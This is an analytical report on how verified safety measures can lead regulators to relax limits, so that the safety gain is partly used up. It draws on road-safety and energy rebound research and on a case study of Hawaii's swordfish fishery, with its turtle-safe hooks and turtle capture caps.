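# Rebound effects when verified safety measures lead to looser limits on risky activities

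## How a safety gain can be used up, and how to measure it

A rebound effect is the loss of part of an expected saving because people do more of whatever became safer, cleaner or cheaper. Economists have studied it mostly in energy use, where a more efficient machine may run for longer, and in road safety, where a better-protected driver may drive faster. Regulation can produce a similar effect if an authority loosens its limit on a dangerous activity after someone shows that a safety device works. The extra activity then brings back some of the harm that the device removed.

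Suppose a county allows a quarry 100 blasts a year. Flying rock damages a nearby house about once in every ten blasts, or about ten houses a year. The owner buys heavy rubber mats to lay over the charges, and a county inspector tests them and finds they halve the damage per blast. Under the old limit, the neighbours could now expect five damaged houses a year. But the county, satisfied with the test, raises the limit to 150 blasts, the owner uses all of them, and the damage averages seven and a half houses a year. The neighbours are still better off than before the mats, but by only half as much as they would have been under the old limit. At 200 blasts the damage would return to ten houses a year, and at 250 it would rise to twelve and a half, more than before the mats.

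The mats are a safety measure, and the inspector's test is verification, a check by someone other than the user. The county's decision is a relaxation, meaning that an authority, or a firm that set its own limit, loosens the limit because of the measure. Blasts are the activity, damage per blast is the harm per unit, and multiplying them gives total harm. Rebound is the share of the expected fall in total harm that is lost because activity grew in response. At 150 blasts, it is 50 per cent. Backfire is a rebound above 100 per cent. Neither happens unless the old limit was binding, meaning that it held the owner below the number of blasts he would otherwise have chosen. An owner with customers for only 80 blasts' worth of stone would keep making 80 even if the county raised the limit.

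A safety gain can lead to more activity in three ways. People may choose to take more risk because they feel protected, they may buy more of the activity because it has become cheaper, or an authority may permit more of it, as the county did. This report is about the third way, regulatory relaxation, which has been studied far less than the other two, so most of the concepts and nearly all of the general estimates have to come from research on drivers and energy use.

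### Drivers who feel safer

Risk compensation is when people behave more riskily after being made safer, with no change in the rules. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, traces the idea to a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin.

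The economist Sam Peltzman applied the idea to government policy in 1975. The United States had begun in 1966 to require seat belts and other safety equipment in all new cars. In Peltzman's model, a driver trades safety against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A safety device makes any given intensity less risky, so a rational driver drives more intensely. The model alone does not determine how much more. The driver could keep most of the extra safety, use up all of it, or even end up at greater risk than before.

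Peltzman estimated the size of the response from American accident data for 1947 to 1972 and concluded that drivers had used up the entire safety gain. Vrolix summarises the results as showing that regulation had no effect on the highway death rate, that the burden of accidents shifted from drivers towards pedestrians, and that accidents causing property damage became more common. The shift towards pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect, is an example of displacement, in which harm moves to people the rule does not cover.

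Wilde proposed a stronger theory, that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior until perceived risk matches it, so compensation is almost complete unless the target changes. The usual example is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first because drivers felt less safe and took more care, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. This fits the theory, but it also fits the much weaker idea that people are careful in unfamiliar conditions. Vrolix notes a more serious problem, that Wilde did not explain how people set the target or how a researcher could measure it.

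Critics challenged Peltzman's statistics almost at once. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch objected that some of the variables were chosen arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that the model left out important factors. He also rebuilt the time-series regressions and found them unstable, which matters because Peltzman used them to predict how many people would have died without the rules. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) called the conclusions unwarranted and cited data Peltzman had not used, in which the standards did reduce deaths. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) showed that reasonable changes to the model changed the result, and they estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the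 1970s.

Not all of these critics denied that drivers respond. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in data over time, but the engineering effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his research "a primitive piece of work" that he would tell an undergraduate to redo. He stood by the theory and said the remaining dispute was about the size of the response in particular cases, which seems right.

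Seat-belt laws offer a better test than the 1966 rules because American states passed them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without one. In 2003 Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use in all the states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where crashes are likely, so a simple comparison can make belts look dangerous, a problem that had misled earlier researchers. Cohen and Einav avoided this by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found no statistically significant rise in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a belt cannot protect and who would suffer if belted drivers became careless.

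They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536. Part of that gap could be due to drivers compensating in ways that hurt only the people inside the car, which the pedestrian test would not detect. Part could also arise because cautious people buckle up first, and those who start later because of a law may drive differently.

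Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 per cent. Their main estimates show no effect on deaths outside the vehicle. But when they weighted states by population, a change from weaker to stronger enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the model. Because the study measures harm per unit, as deaths per mile driven, it would not show whether belts also led people to drive more miles.

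The best-known later evidence for Peltzman's view comes from airbags and antilock brakes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. During that time, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

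The data support that conclusion only weakly. The central estimate was that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 70 per cent to a rise of roughly 30 per cent. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The paper is also inconsistent about the benchmark. The inference of considerable offsetting comes from a footnote, which compares the 20 per cent with an official engineering prediction of as much as 40 per cent for such injuries. But the main text gives the official prediction as 20 per cent for injuries and 40 per cent for deaths. If the main text is right, the central estimate equals the prediction and shows no offset.

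Two of the same economists have since argued that most of the field cannot settle the matter, because its methods cannot separate what a device does from how people react to it. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that crash tests hold the driver's behaviour fixed, while police reports cover only drivers who crashed. They give more credit to comparisons across whole states or regions, but these depend on policy happening to create a useful comparison and can answer only a narrow range of questions. Seat-belt laws did create such comparisons, and the evidence is fairly clear that drivers did not give back the whole safety gain from belts. The evidence on airbags is too thin to support a conclusion.

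### Machines that become cheaper to run

In energy use, activity can grow without anyone feeling safer. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued against the hope that better steam engines would make Britain's coal last longer. An engine that does the same work with less coal makes steam power cheaper, which attracts new users and new uses. If enough of them appear, total coal use rises even though each engine burns less. This effect was later named backfire.

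Energy economists now classify rebound by where the extra consumption occurs. The International Risk Governance Council's *The Rebound Effect* (2013) defines a direct rebound as heavier use of whatever became more efficient, such as lamps that stay on longer because they cost less to run. An indirect rebound occurs when people spend the saved money on something else that uses energy, as when a household insulates its house and puts some of the savings on heating toward a flight. An economy-wide rebound includes the changes in prices and production that follow when many people and firms become more efficient at the same time.

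If a new car burns 20 per cent less fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 10 per cent further, fuel use falls to 1.1 times 0.8, or 88 per cent of what it was. The owner saves 12 per cent instead of the 20 per cent expected with no extra driving, so the direct rebound is 40 per cent of the expected saving.

Empirical estimates of direct rebound vary widely. The Council's review found a range from zero to 60 per cent in homes and from 4 to 87 per cent in transport, with very little sign of backfire from household efficiency in developed countries. It gave no range for economy-wide effects, which were far less studied and highly uncertain. That review is more than a decade old. *Towards the prevention of rebound effects in Europe and beyond*, a policy brief for the European Commission by Guzzo, Andrew and colleagues (2025), draws on 530 recorded instances of rebound from sustainability measures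 of every kind, with about three quarters of the studies being on energy efficiency. Among the 192 instances with a single numerical estimate, the median rebound was 50 per cent (the brief's list of highlights gives about 47). Backfire occurred in 80 of the 530 instances, or 15 per cent.

That median is a poor rule of thumb because the individual estimates range from minus 2,176 to plus 7,000 per cent, where a negative number means that people's response added to the saving. Even for efficiency improvements in housing alone, they range from about minus 46 to plus 550 per cent. Guzzo and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in definitions, data, estimation methods and study boundaries. The boundary alone can change the result. For the household with the insulated house, a researcher who counts only heating fuel may find almost no rebound, while one who also counts the flight may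 find that emissions went up. Economy-wide figures have the widest boundary and depend most heavily on a model of how prices and industries adjust.

Some of the scatter probably reflects real differences in how much people were going without. The Council thought that rebounds could be large among low-income groups and in developing countries, where research was scarce. A family that could not afford to heat all its rooms is somewhat like the quarry owner under a binding limit, and will use more as soon as it can, while a family that was already warm has little use for extra heat even if it gets cheaper.

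### Limits that an authority loosens

When an authority relaxes a limit, activity can grow even if nobody feels safer and nothing costs less. The quarry owner may feel no safer about each blast than before, and may even pay more for it, since mats cost money. He blasts more because the county now allows blasting he already wanted to do.

That affects the likely size of the rebound. A driver's response to an airbag depends on habit and temperament, and a household's response to a cheaper lamp depends on how much more light it wants. Where a limit was strongly binding, there may be a lot of unmet demand, and activity can jump to the new limit within weeks. But the authority chooses the size of the jump. Before it signs anything, the county can work out how much damage 150 blasts would do with mats, and it can choose 120 instead. It can also add a hard cap on total harm. Unlike a limit on the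 harm done by each unit, the cap stops the activity once total harm reaches it.

The routes can also operate at the same time. With a higher limit, the owner may spread the cost of the mats over more blasts and sell stone more cheaply. His crew, used to working behind mats, may also grow careless about where they place the charges. A before-and-after count of damaged houses would show only the combined effect.

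Existing research gives little guidance on how large such rebounds usually are. Guzzo and colleagues note that the effects of policy on rebound are mostly unknown, since most studies assume a costless efficiency gain that comes from outside and isn't tied to any particular policy. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer by studying a period when American policy was both requiring restraint systems in cars and relaxing the maximum speed limit. They estimated that the two policies together would reduce deaths only modestly, partly because drivers offset some of the protection themselves, though their estimates of this offset were imprecise. Their case is similar to the quarry case but not the same, because the two policies ran side by side and the higher speed limit was not granted in return for the belts.

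### The arithmetic

Let *s* be the share by which the safety measure cuts harm per unit, and *g* the share by which the relaxation raises activity. If activity was *A* and harm per unit was *h*, total harm was *Ah*. Afterwards activity is (1 + *g*)*A* and harm per unit is (1 − *s*)*h*, so that

total harm, as a multiple of its old level = (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*).

With no growth in activity, total harm would have fallen by *s*. It actually falls by 1 − (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*), which works out at *s* − *g*(1 − *s*). The part that went missing is *g*(1 − *s*), and rebound is that part divided by the fall that people expected:

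rebound = *g*(1 − *s*) / *s*.

Break-even growth is the growth in activity that uses up the whole gain. Setting rebound equal to 1 and solving for *g* gives

break-even growth = *s* / (1 − *s*).

Rebound therefore equals actual growth divided by break-even growth. For the quarry, *s* is 0.5 and break-even growth is 100 per cent, so growth of 50 per cent means a rebound of 50 per cent. The table gives break-even growth for three sizes of safety gain and shows what happens to each gain if activity grows by half.

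| Cut in harm per unit (*s*) | Break-even growth | Total harm if activity grows by half | Rebound if activity grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 120 per cent of old level | 200 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 75 per cent of old level | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 900 per cent | 15 per cent of old level | about 6 per cent |

A modest safety measure leaves little room for activity to grow before the gain is lost. If a device removes a fifth of the harm per unit of activity, a one-third increase in activity more than cancels the gain. If it removes nine tenths, total harm would still fall under almost any increase a regulator would plausibly allow.

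That reassurance holds only if the nine-tenths figure is correct. Suppose a regulator believes that *s* is 0.9 and lets activity rise to six times its old level, expecting total harm to fall to 60 per cent of what it was. If *s* is really 0.8, total harm rises to 120 per cent. Although the estimate is off by only 0.1, the harm that remains per unit of activity is double what the regulator thought, and so is the total. Break-even growth drops from 900 per cent to 400. Overestimates of this kind do occur. The American government's figure for lives saved by higher seat-belt use was roughly two to four times what Cohen and Einav found.

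A test of mats on a range, like a crash test of a car, measures *s* with everyone's behaviour unchanged. If the crew then grow careless, harm per blast falls by less than the test showed, so *s* should be measured in the working quarry. Faster driving after an airbag is fitted would also reduce *s*, as long as miles are the unit of activity, whereas extra trips would be counted in *g*.

The formulas also assume that the added units are as dangerous as the old ones, which may not be true. If the owner has already worked the rock furthest from the houses, the fifty extra blasts will be closer to the houses, and the average harm per blast will rise even though every mat works as well as it did in the test.

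### What to compare with

*g* counts only the growth that the relaxation caused. Suppose the quarry was making 80 blasts a year under its limit of 100, the county raised the limit to 150, and a building boom then took the number to 130. A plain before-and-after comparison gives growth of 63 per cent. But the boom would have raised the number to 100 under the old limit, so the relaxation caused only the rise from 100 to 130. *g* is therefore 0.3 and the rebound is 30 per cent. In a slump, the same comparison can understate *g*, because activity may stay flat after a relaxation when it would have fallen without it. The usual remedy is to find similar places that did not change their rules, as Anderson and colleagues did with states that had no belt law of a given kind. Where a regulator relaxes a limit for everybody at once, no such comparison exists and any value of *g* is partly guesswork.

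An activity that was previously banned needs two baselines. Suppose the quarry used to make 100 blasts and damage ten houses a year. The county banned blasting, then later let the owner reopen with mats at 120 blasts a year, which damage six houses. That is six more houses a year than under the ban, and percentage growth in blasting is undefined because it started from zero. Compared with the time before the ban, it is four fewer. Mats would have spared five houses if blasting had stayed at 100, so the rebound is 20 per cent. Both comparisons are correct, and opposing sides in a dispute are likely to quote one each. Which matters more depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the county would have kept the ban permanently, the reopening has made the neighbours worse off. If the ban was meant to last only until someone found a way to control the rock, the period before it is the fairer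 baseline. The ban may also have moved damage to the next county, if builders bought their stone from a quarry there that used no mats.

Rebound alone cannot show that relaxing a limit was wrong, because more activity usually also brings benefits, such as more stone, warmer rooms or quicker journeys. The International Risk Governance Council made this point about energy, and wanted research on how much rebound improves people's lives as well as on how much extra fuel is burned as a result.

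In the quarry example, suppose repairing a house costs $20,000, so that each blast does an average of $2,000 of damage without mats and $1,000 with them, and that each blast is worth $1,500 to the owner and his customers after all other costs, including the mats. Without mats, each blast was a net loss of $500 for the county as a whole, so a strict limit made sense. With mats, each blast is a net gain of $500. At 250 blasts a year, the rebound is 150 per cent, a clear backfire, and 12.5 houses are damaged a year instead of 10. The county as a whole is still $75,000 a year better off than it would be at 100 blasts with mats. An extra blast is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the harm that remains after the safety measure, whatever the rebound percentage.

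The neighbours may object to this, because the $1,500 goes to the owner and his customers while the neighbours are left with broken roofs. Unless the owner pays for repairs, a decision that passes the test still leaves them worse off. The test also requires putting a price on the harm, which is fairly easy for roof tiles but much harder for deaths or the loss of a species.

The quarry owner may also have bought the mats only because the county had promised him more blasts. Rebound is measured by comparing what happened with a case in which he has the mats but the old limit still applies. If he would never have bought the mats under the old limit, that case would not have occurred, and the real alternative to seven and a half damaged houses a year was ten.

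## Hawaii's swordfish fishery: reopened with turtle-safe hooks

Swordfish boats from Hawaii fish with longlines, each carrying more than a thousand baited hooks. The hooks hang within about 100 metres of the surface and sometimes catch loggerhead and leatherback turtles. A federal court closed the fishery in 2001 to protect these turtles, and the government let it reopen in 2004 with hooks and bait that catch far fewer turtles. At the end of 2009 the government also lifted its limit on how much the boats could fish. The case resembles that of the quarry that reopened with mats. The fishery's records are unusually complete because a government observer has sailed on every swordfish trip since 2004.

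The risky activity here is fishing, measured in sets per year. A set is one laying-out of the line. The harm is turtle captures, and a turtle counts as captured if it gets hooked or tangled, whether or not the crew bring it aboard. Crews release nearly all captured turtles alive, but some die afterwards. In 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS, also called NOAA Fisheries), the federal agency in charge of the fishery, expected 34 loggerhead captures a year to cause seven deaths.

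Much of the history comes from the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Framework to Manage Loggerhead and Leatherback Sea Turtle Interactions* (2018), a draft plan for new turtle rules. The council manages the fishery with NMFS and favours it. In October 2017 the council preferred to abolish the caps on turtle captures, and it dropped that option only after captures jumped and a court ruled against NMFS. The plan's counts of sets and turtles come from NMFS observers, so they depend little on the council's views. Its claims about what foreign fleets do when Hawaiian boats stay in port need more caution.

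### The terms of the reopening

The 2004 rules required boats to use large circle hooks instead of the usual J-shaped ones, and mackerel-type fish instead of squid as bait. A circle hook has a point that curves back towards the shank, and a large one is hard for a turtle to swallow. Boats also had to carry tools for removing hooks from turtles.

In addition to relying on the gear, NMFS limited the fleet to 2,120 sets a year, about half the average for 1994 to 1999, and distributed them through certificates. If the fleet caught 17 loggerheads or 16 leatherbacks in a calendar year, the fishery would close until January. The limits were meant to hold down fishing and turtle captures while the agency learned how the gear performed.

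Researchers tested similar gear against control sets in an experimental fishery in 2002, during the closure, but the better evidence comes from ordinary fishing. In a 2007 evaluation that the council cites, Gilman and Kobayashi compared turtle captures per unit of effort between May 2004 and March 2007 with those from 1994 to 2001, when boats used the old gear. The rate fell by about 90 per cent for loggerheads, 85 per cent for leatherbacks and 89 per cent for all turtles together. In 2017, Swimmer and colleagues extended the comparison to 2014 and found reductions of 95 per cent for loggerheads and 84 per cent for leatherbacks.

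These figures measure the safety gain on working boats, so they already include the effect of any carelessness among crews who trusted the new hooks. However, the boats changed hooks and bait together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Turtle numbers and sea conditions may also have differed between the periods, and full observer coverage began only in 2004. Still, a reduction this large that remains visible after ten years is hard to attribute to chance.

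With a 90 per cent cut in loggerhead captures per set, fishing would have to grow by 900 per cent to cancel the benefit. The fleet made roughly 4,240 sets a year in the late 1990s, so it would have needed more than 40,000 to catch as many loggerheads as before. At the new limit of 2,120 sets, it would catch about 5 per cent as many. Compared with keeping the fishery closed, however, every turtle that Hawaiian boats caught was an additional one.

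### Removing the limit on sets

By 2009 the gear had a good record, and NMFS proposed to loosen the rules. Its stated aim, in *International Fisheries Regulations; Fisheries in the Western Pacific; Pelagic Fisheries*, was to give the boats more opportunity to harvest swordfish sustainably. The final rule appeared in December 2009 and took effect the next month. It abolished the limit on sets and raised the loggerhead cap from 17 to 46, according to NMFS's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries*, a later notice on the same rules.

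The table shows what followed. The sets and captures up to 2017 come from the council. The caps, and the captures for 2018 and 2019, come from NOAA Fisheries' *Sea Turtle Interactions in the Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery* (2020). The number of sets in 2019 comes from a news report, Environment Hawaii's *Wespac* (2020). The later rows come from NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-Set Longline Fishery Quarterly and Annual Status Report 2021* (2022) and the 2022 to 2025 reports in the same series. A dash marks a missing total, and the table leaves out 2020, for which NOAA's running count stops in early November.

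| Year | Sets | Loggerheads caught | Loggerhead cap | Leatherbacks caught | Leatherback cap | Loggerheads per 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 135 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 16 | 7.4 |
| 2005 | 1,645 | 12 | 17 | 8 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 2006 | 850 | 17 | 17 | 2 | 16 | 20.0 |
| 2007 | 1,570 | 15 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 2008 | 1,605 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 2009 | 1,761 | 3 | 17 | 9 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 2010 | 1,875 | 7 | 46 | 8 | 16 | 3.7 |
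| 2011 | 1,463 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 2012 | 1,369 | 5 | 17, then 34 | 7 | 16, then 26 | 3.7 |
| 2013 | 961 | 5 | 34 | 11 | 26 | 5.2 |
| 2014 | 1,337 | 15 | 34 | 16 | 26 | 11.2 |
| 2015 | 1,156 | 13 | 34 | 5 | 26 | 11.2 |
| 2016 | 727 | 15 | 34 | 5 | 26 | 20.6 |
| 2017 | 973 | 21 | 34 | 4 | 26 | 21.6 |
| 2018 | – | 33 | 34 | 6 | 26 | – |
| 2019 | 300 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 26 | 56.7 |
| 2021 | 791 | 19 | none | 3 | 16 | 24.0 |
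| 2022 | 1,028 | 24 | none | 11 | 16 | 23.3 |
| 2023 | 859 | 48 | none | 11 | 16 | 55.9 |
| 2024 | 845 | 37 | none | 8 | 16 | 43.8 |
| 2025 | 945 | 35 | none | 10 | 16 | 37.0 |

The agency's tables sometimes differ from the council's by one turtle, partly because officials have used different dates to decide which year a capture belongs to. These differences do not affect the argument.

Removing the limit on sets had almost no effect, because the limit had not constrained the fleet as a whole. The fleet made 1,761 sets in 2009, 83 per cent of what the limit allowed. The number peaked at 1,875 in 2010 and had fallen to 727 by 2016. Even if the new rule caused the whole increase of 114 sets in 2010, activity grew by only 6.5 per cent, and the rebound for loggerheads was under 1 per cent. The certificates may have held back a few boats that wanted to make more sets than they were allowed, but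 the small increase in 2010 suggests that any such effect was slight.

It is harder to explain why the fleet shrank, but the turtle caps may have kept it small after the limit on sets was removed. A boat that prepares for a swordfish season can lose most of it if the fleet reaches a cap in March. Environment Hawaii named the threat of closure as one of the main reasons for low interest in swordfish in 2019, when only 14 boats took part.

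The caps explain 2019 much better than they explain the years before it. NMFS doubled the loggerhead cap to 34 in November 2012 and raised the leatherback cap to 26, but sets fell from 1,369 that year to 961 in 2013. The fleet kept shrinking in the following years and reached neither new cap. After NMFS removed the loggerhead cap in 2020, fishing recovered from its low, but it averaged only about 890 sets a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with nearly 1,500 from 2005 to 2009. If fear of the caps had been the main restraint, fishing should have grown more after 2012 and again after 2020.

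Returns from swordfish fishing also seem to have fallen before the limit on sets ended. According to the council, the fleet's adjusted revenue peaked in 2007 at $8.5 million, while its catch peaked in 2008 at 4.3 million pounds. Boats therefore landed more fish for less money in 2008 than in 2007, so the average price had dropped. In 2010 they made more sets than in 2008 but landed less fish, so the catch per set had also fallen. These inferences rest on two peaks and don't account for costs such as fuel, but they suggest that returns were weak at the time when a looser rule might have encouraged growth.

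The swordfish boats could also fish for tuna instead. Hawaii's longline permits, capped at 164, cover both fish, and a captain only has to declare before each trip which one he is after. NOAA Fisheries' *Seabird Interactions and Mitigation Efforts in Hawaiʻi Pelagic Longline Fisheries* (2024) reports that the fleet made 21,102 sets for tuna and 852 for swordfish in 2023, and that nearly all the swordfish boats also fish for tuna during the year. The 14 boats that fished for swordfish in 2019 later switched to bigeye tuna. The tuna market is far larger than the swordfish fishery ever was. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2026) put revenue from all of Hawaii's open-ocean fishing in 2025 at almost $120 million, with higher prices making up for a smaller catch.

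Because captains can switch to tuna easily, a modest change in prices or in the risk of closure could empty the swordfish fishery quickly, though easy switching alone does not explain why they preferred tuna. Weak returns on swordfish and the ease of switching probably caused most of the decline after 2010, with the caps adding to it and becoming the main cause in 2019. No similar fishery kept its limit on sets, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. Tuna boats also catch some turtles, so switching to tuna removes only part of a boat's harm.

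### More turtles per set, with the same hooks

In 2010 the fleet caught 7 loggerheads in 1,875 sets, or 3.7 per 1,000. In 2017 it caught 21 in 973 sets, or 21.6 per 1,000, nearly six times the 2010 rate. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, but if captures are independent, the true rate probably rose by a factor of between about 2.5 and 14. Captures tend to cluster, which widens that range, though the high rates in later years suggest that the increase was real.

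When turtle captures surged in December 2017 and January 2018, the boats were using the same hooks as before. NMFS scientists compared those months with the same months in earlier years and found nothing unusual in where the boats fished, or in their gear, bait and timing. A few boats caught most of the turtles, but a large proportion of the fleet caught at least one.

The number of turtles caught each time a line is set depends on how many are near the line and on the chance that a nearby turtle gets caught. Circle hooks reduce only that chance, so if six times as many loggerheads swim through the fishing grounds, the same hooks will catch roughly six times as many.

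North Pacific loggerheads hatch on beaches in Japan, where the council reports that nests increased from 2,064 in 1997 to 5,167 in 2005, more than 10,000 in 2008 and a record 15,396 in 2013. The size of most loggerheads the boats caught in the winter of 2017–18 suggests they were three to ten years old, which means many would have hatched in the years of heavy nesting. In 2018, NMFS was still investigating the link between the nesting and the catch and had not proved it.

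Water temperature also affects how many loggerheads are caught. Most captures have happened where the sea surface is between 17.5 and 18.5°C (Siders 2023, *Evaluation of a long-term information tool*), and a public service called TurtleWatch maps that band each day so that captains can avoid it. If the band lies across the best swordfish grounds one year, captures could rise without any change in the number of turtles. But during the 2017–18 surge in captures, boats fished inside and outside the band in about their usual proportions, so growing turtle numbers are the more likely cause.

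Leatherback captures provide a partial check on whether crews had become careless or stopped using the gear properly, since either should have raised captures of both species. The leatherback rate was 4.3 per 1,000 sets in 2010 and 4.1 in 2017. It later rose, averaging 9.6 from 2021 to 2025 compared with 3.5 from 2005 to 2009. Those averages are based on 43 and 26 animals, and the cause of the rise is unclear.

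None of the increase in loggerhead captures between 2010 and 2017 was rebound, because activity fell. The turtle totals from before and after the limit on sets was lifted would look like backfire if compared on their own. The increase also doesn't show that the hooks had stopped working. If they still prevented 90 per cent of captures, the old gear would have caught about 210 loggerheads in 2017, rather than 21. It may also make sense to count harm as a share of the population, because 21 captures from a growing population may do less damage to the species than seven from a small one, although the harm to each captured turtle is the same.

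### How the hard caps worked

The fleet first reached a hard cap on 20 March 2006, when it caught its seventeenth loggerhead, and the fishery closed for the rest of the year. March is normally the peak of the season. According to the council, catch that year was 37 per cent lower, and revenue 46 per cent lower, than in the years before and after. The fishery closed again on 18 November 2011, after the fleet caught its sixteenth leatherback, but this affected only the last weeks of the year.

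A cap works only if the fishing stops soon after the fleet reaches it. In 2006 the boats made 850 sets in 79 days, or about 75 a week, and caught 20 loggerheads per 1,000 sets. Another week at that pace would have added one or two loggerheads on average, taking the total about 9 per cent over the cap, or more if the boats had run into a cluster. In February 2007, NMFS's *Fisheries in the Western Pacific; Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries* (2007) permanently abolished a seven-day delay in closing the fishery. When the agency loosened the other rules at the end of 2009, it had to publish a correction, *International Fisheries Regulations; Fisheries in the Western Pacific; Pelagic Fisheries* (2010), to keep the closure procedure in force. Quick closure also requires a quick and honest count, and providing one is a large part of the observers' job.

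A cap on loggerhead captures limits the total even when captures per set rise, as they did here. The old limit of 2,120 sets, by contrast, would have allowed about 8 captures at the 2010 rate and about 46 at the 2017 rate. A cap of 17 would have stopped the boats at 17, without anyone needing to know why the rate had changed or whether the hooks still worked as well as in the trials.

A cap on turtle captures also has drawbacks. Reaching it closes the fishery to every boat, even if only a few caught the turtles, so a captain gains little by being careful if others are not. When the cap is binding, safer hooks let the boats make more sets before they reach it, but the number of turtles they catch in a year stays the same. The full safety gain goes into extra fishing, although total harm still cannot exceed the cap.

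The level of the cap therefore matters, and in this fishery it has changed repeatedly. Six days after NMFS published the 2009 rule, the Turtle Island Restoration Network, the Center for Biological Diversity and Kahea, a Hawaiian environmental group, challenged it. The litigation returned the loggerhead cap to 17 for 2011 but did not restore the limit on sets. In November 2012 NMFS raised the caps to 34 loggerheads and 26 leatherbacks to match a new official assessment of the fishery's effect on endangered species, as explained in its *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries; Revised Limits on Sea Turtle Interactions*.

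In December 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the loggerhead part of that assessment. NMFS had found that the fishery did not jeopardise the species, but the judges held, two to one, that it had not reconciled this finding with a climate-based model that projected a decline. They upheld its finding on leatherbacks. The resulting settlement, set out in NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery; Court Order* (2018), closed the fishery from May 2018 until the end of that year and reinstated the cap of 17 from January 2019. The fleet had caught 33 loggerheads by the time of the closure, one short of the old cap. Under the cap of 17, the fishery stayed open until 19 March 2019.

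NMFS weakened the caps as a safeguard by setting each one equal to the number of captures its scientists expected. The council concedes that the limits need not have biological significance. After the surge of 2017–18, the scientists forecast up to 37 loggerhead captures in a year, and the council asked for a cap of 37. A cap that follows the forecast rises when captures rise, which is when it would otherwise start to restrict fishing.

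### The loggerhead cap removed

NMFS went further than the council had asked in 2018. *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) abolished the loggerhead cap in September 2020 and cut the leatherback cap from 26 back to 16. It also limited each trip to five loggerheads and two leatherbacks. A boat that reaches either limit must stop fishing and return to port before it can go out for swordfish again, and a boat that reaches a limit twice in a year may face further restrictions. The trip limits place some of the consequences of captures on the boats that make them, but the rule sets no limit on the fleet's total loggerhead captures.

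NMFS treated the species differently because its scientists estimated that the number of nesting loggerheads was growing by 2.4 per cent a year, while the number of nesting leatherbacks was shrinking by 5.3 per cent. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the range for loggerheads ran from a fall of 10.8 per cent a year to a rise of 15.6 per cent. The agency concluded that a fleet-wide cap was not needed to conserve loggerheads for the time being.

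Removing the loggerhead cap, unlike removing the limit on sets, allowed more fishing and more captures. The fleet caught 35 loggerheads in the first three months of 2023, 32 in the same months of 2024 and 18 in those of 2025, so the old cap of 17 would have closed the fishery before April in each year. Instead, the boats made 1,037 sets after March, 39 per cent of their total for the three years. Over the three years they caught 120 loggerheads, whereas the old cap would have stopped them at about 51. The exact difference is uncertain, because captains might have fished earlier or stayed away altogether with a cap in force. The leatherback cap of 16 did not close the fishery between 2021 and 2025, when the highest yearly total was 11.

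The decision was closer to a judgement that loggerheads could bear more harm, and was not strictly a rebound from safer hooks. The boats had used the same hooks for 16 years, and NMFS justified the change by the state of the loggerhead population. Trip limits were the only new safeguard.

One objection to the 2020 rule was that NMFS had not compared the turtles' prospects with and without the fishery. NMFS replied that its scientists did not finish the model for that comparison until March 2020, nine months after the assessment behind the rule, and that the results supported its conclusions. The model showed no discernible difference for loggerheads. For leatherbacks, the two projections began to differ only around 2060, when about 24 nesting females would be left even without the fishery. The projected extinction came five years sooner with the fishery than without it.

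NMFS attributed those five years to the unrealistic assumption that boats would keep catching the same number of leatherbacks even as the population shrank. The objectors took the same model as confirmation that the fishery speeds up the decline of a species already in jeopardy, which they argued the law forbids. NMFS is probably right about the assumption, but the two sides also disagree about how much extra harm to a declining population is too much, which a model can't settle.

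### Turtles caught by other fleets

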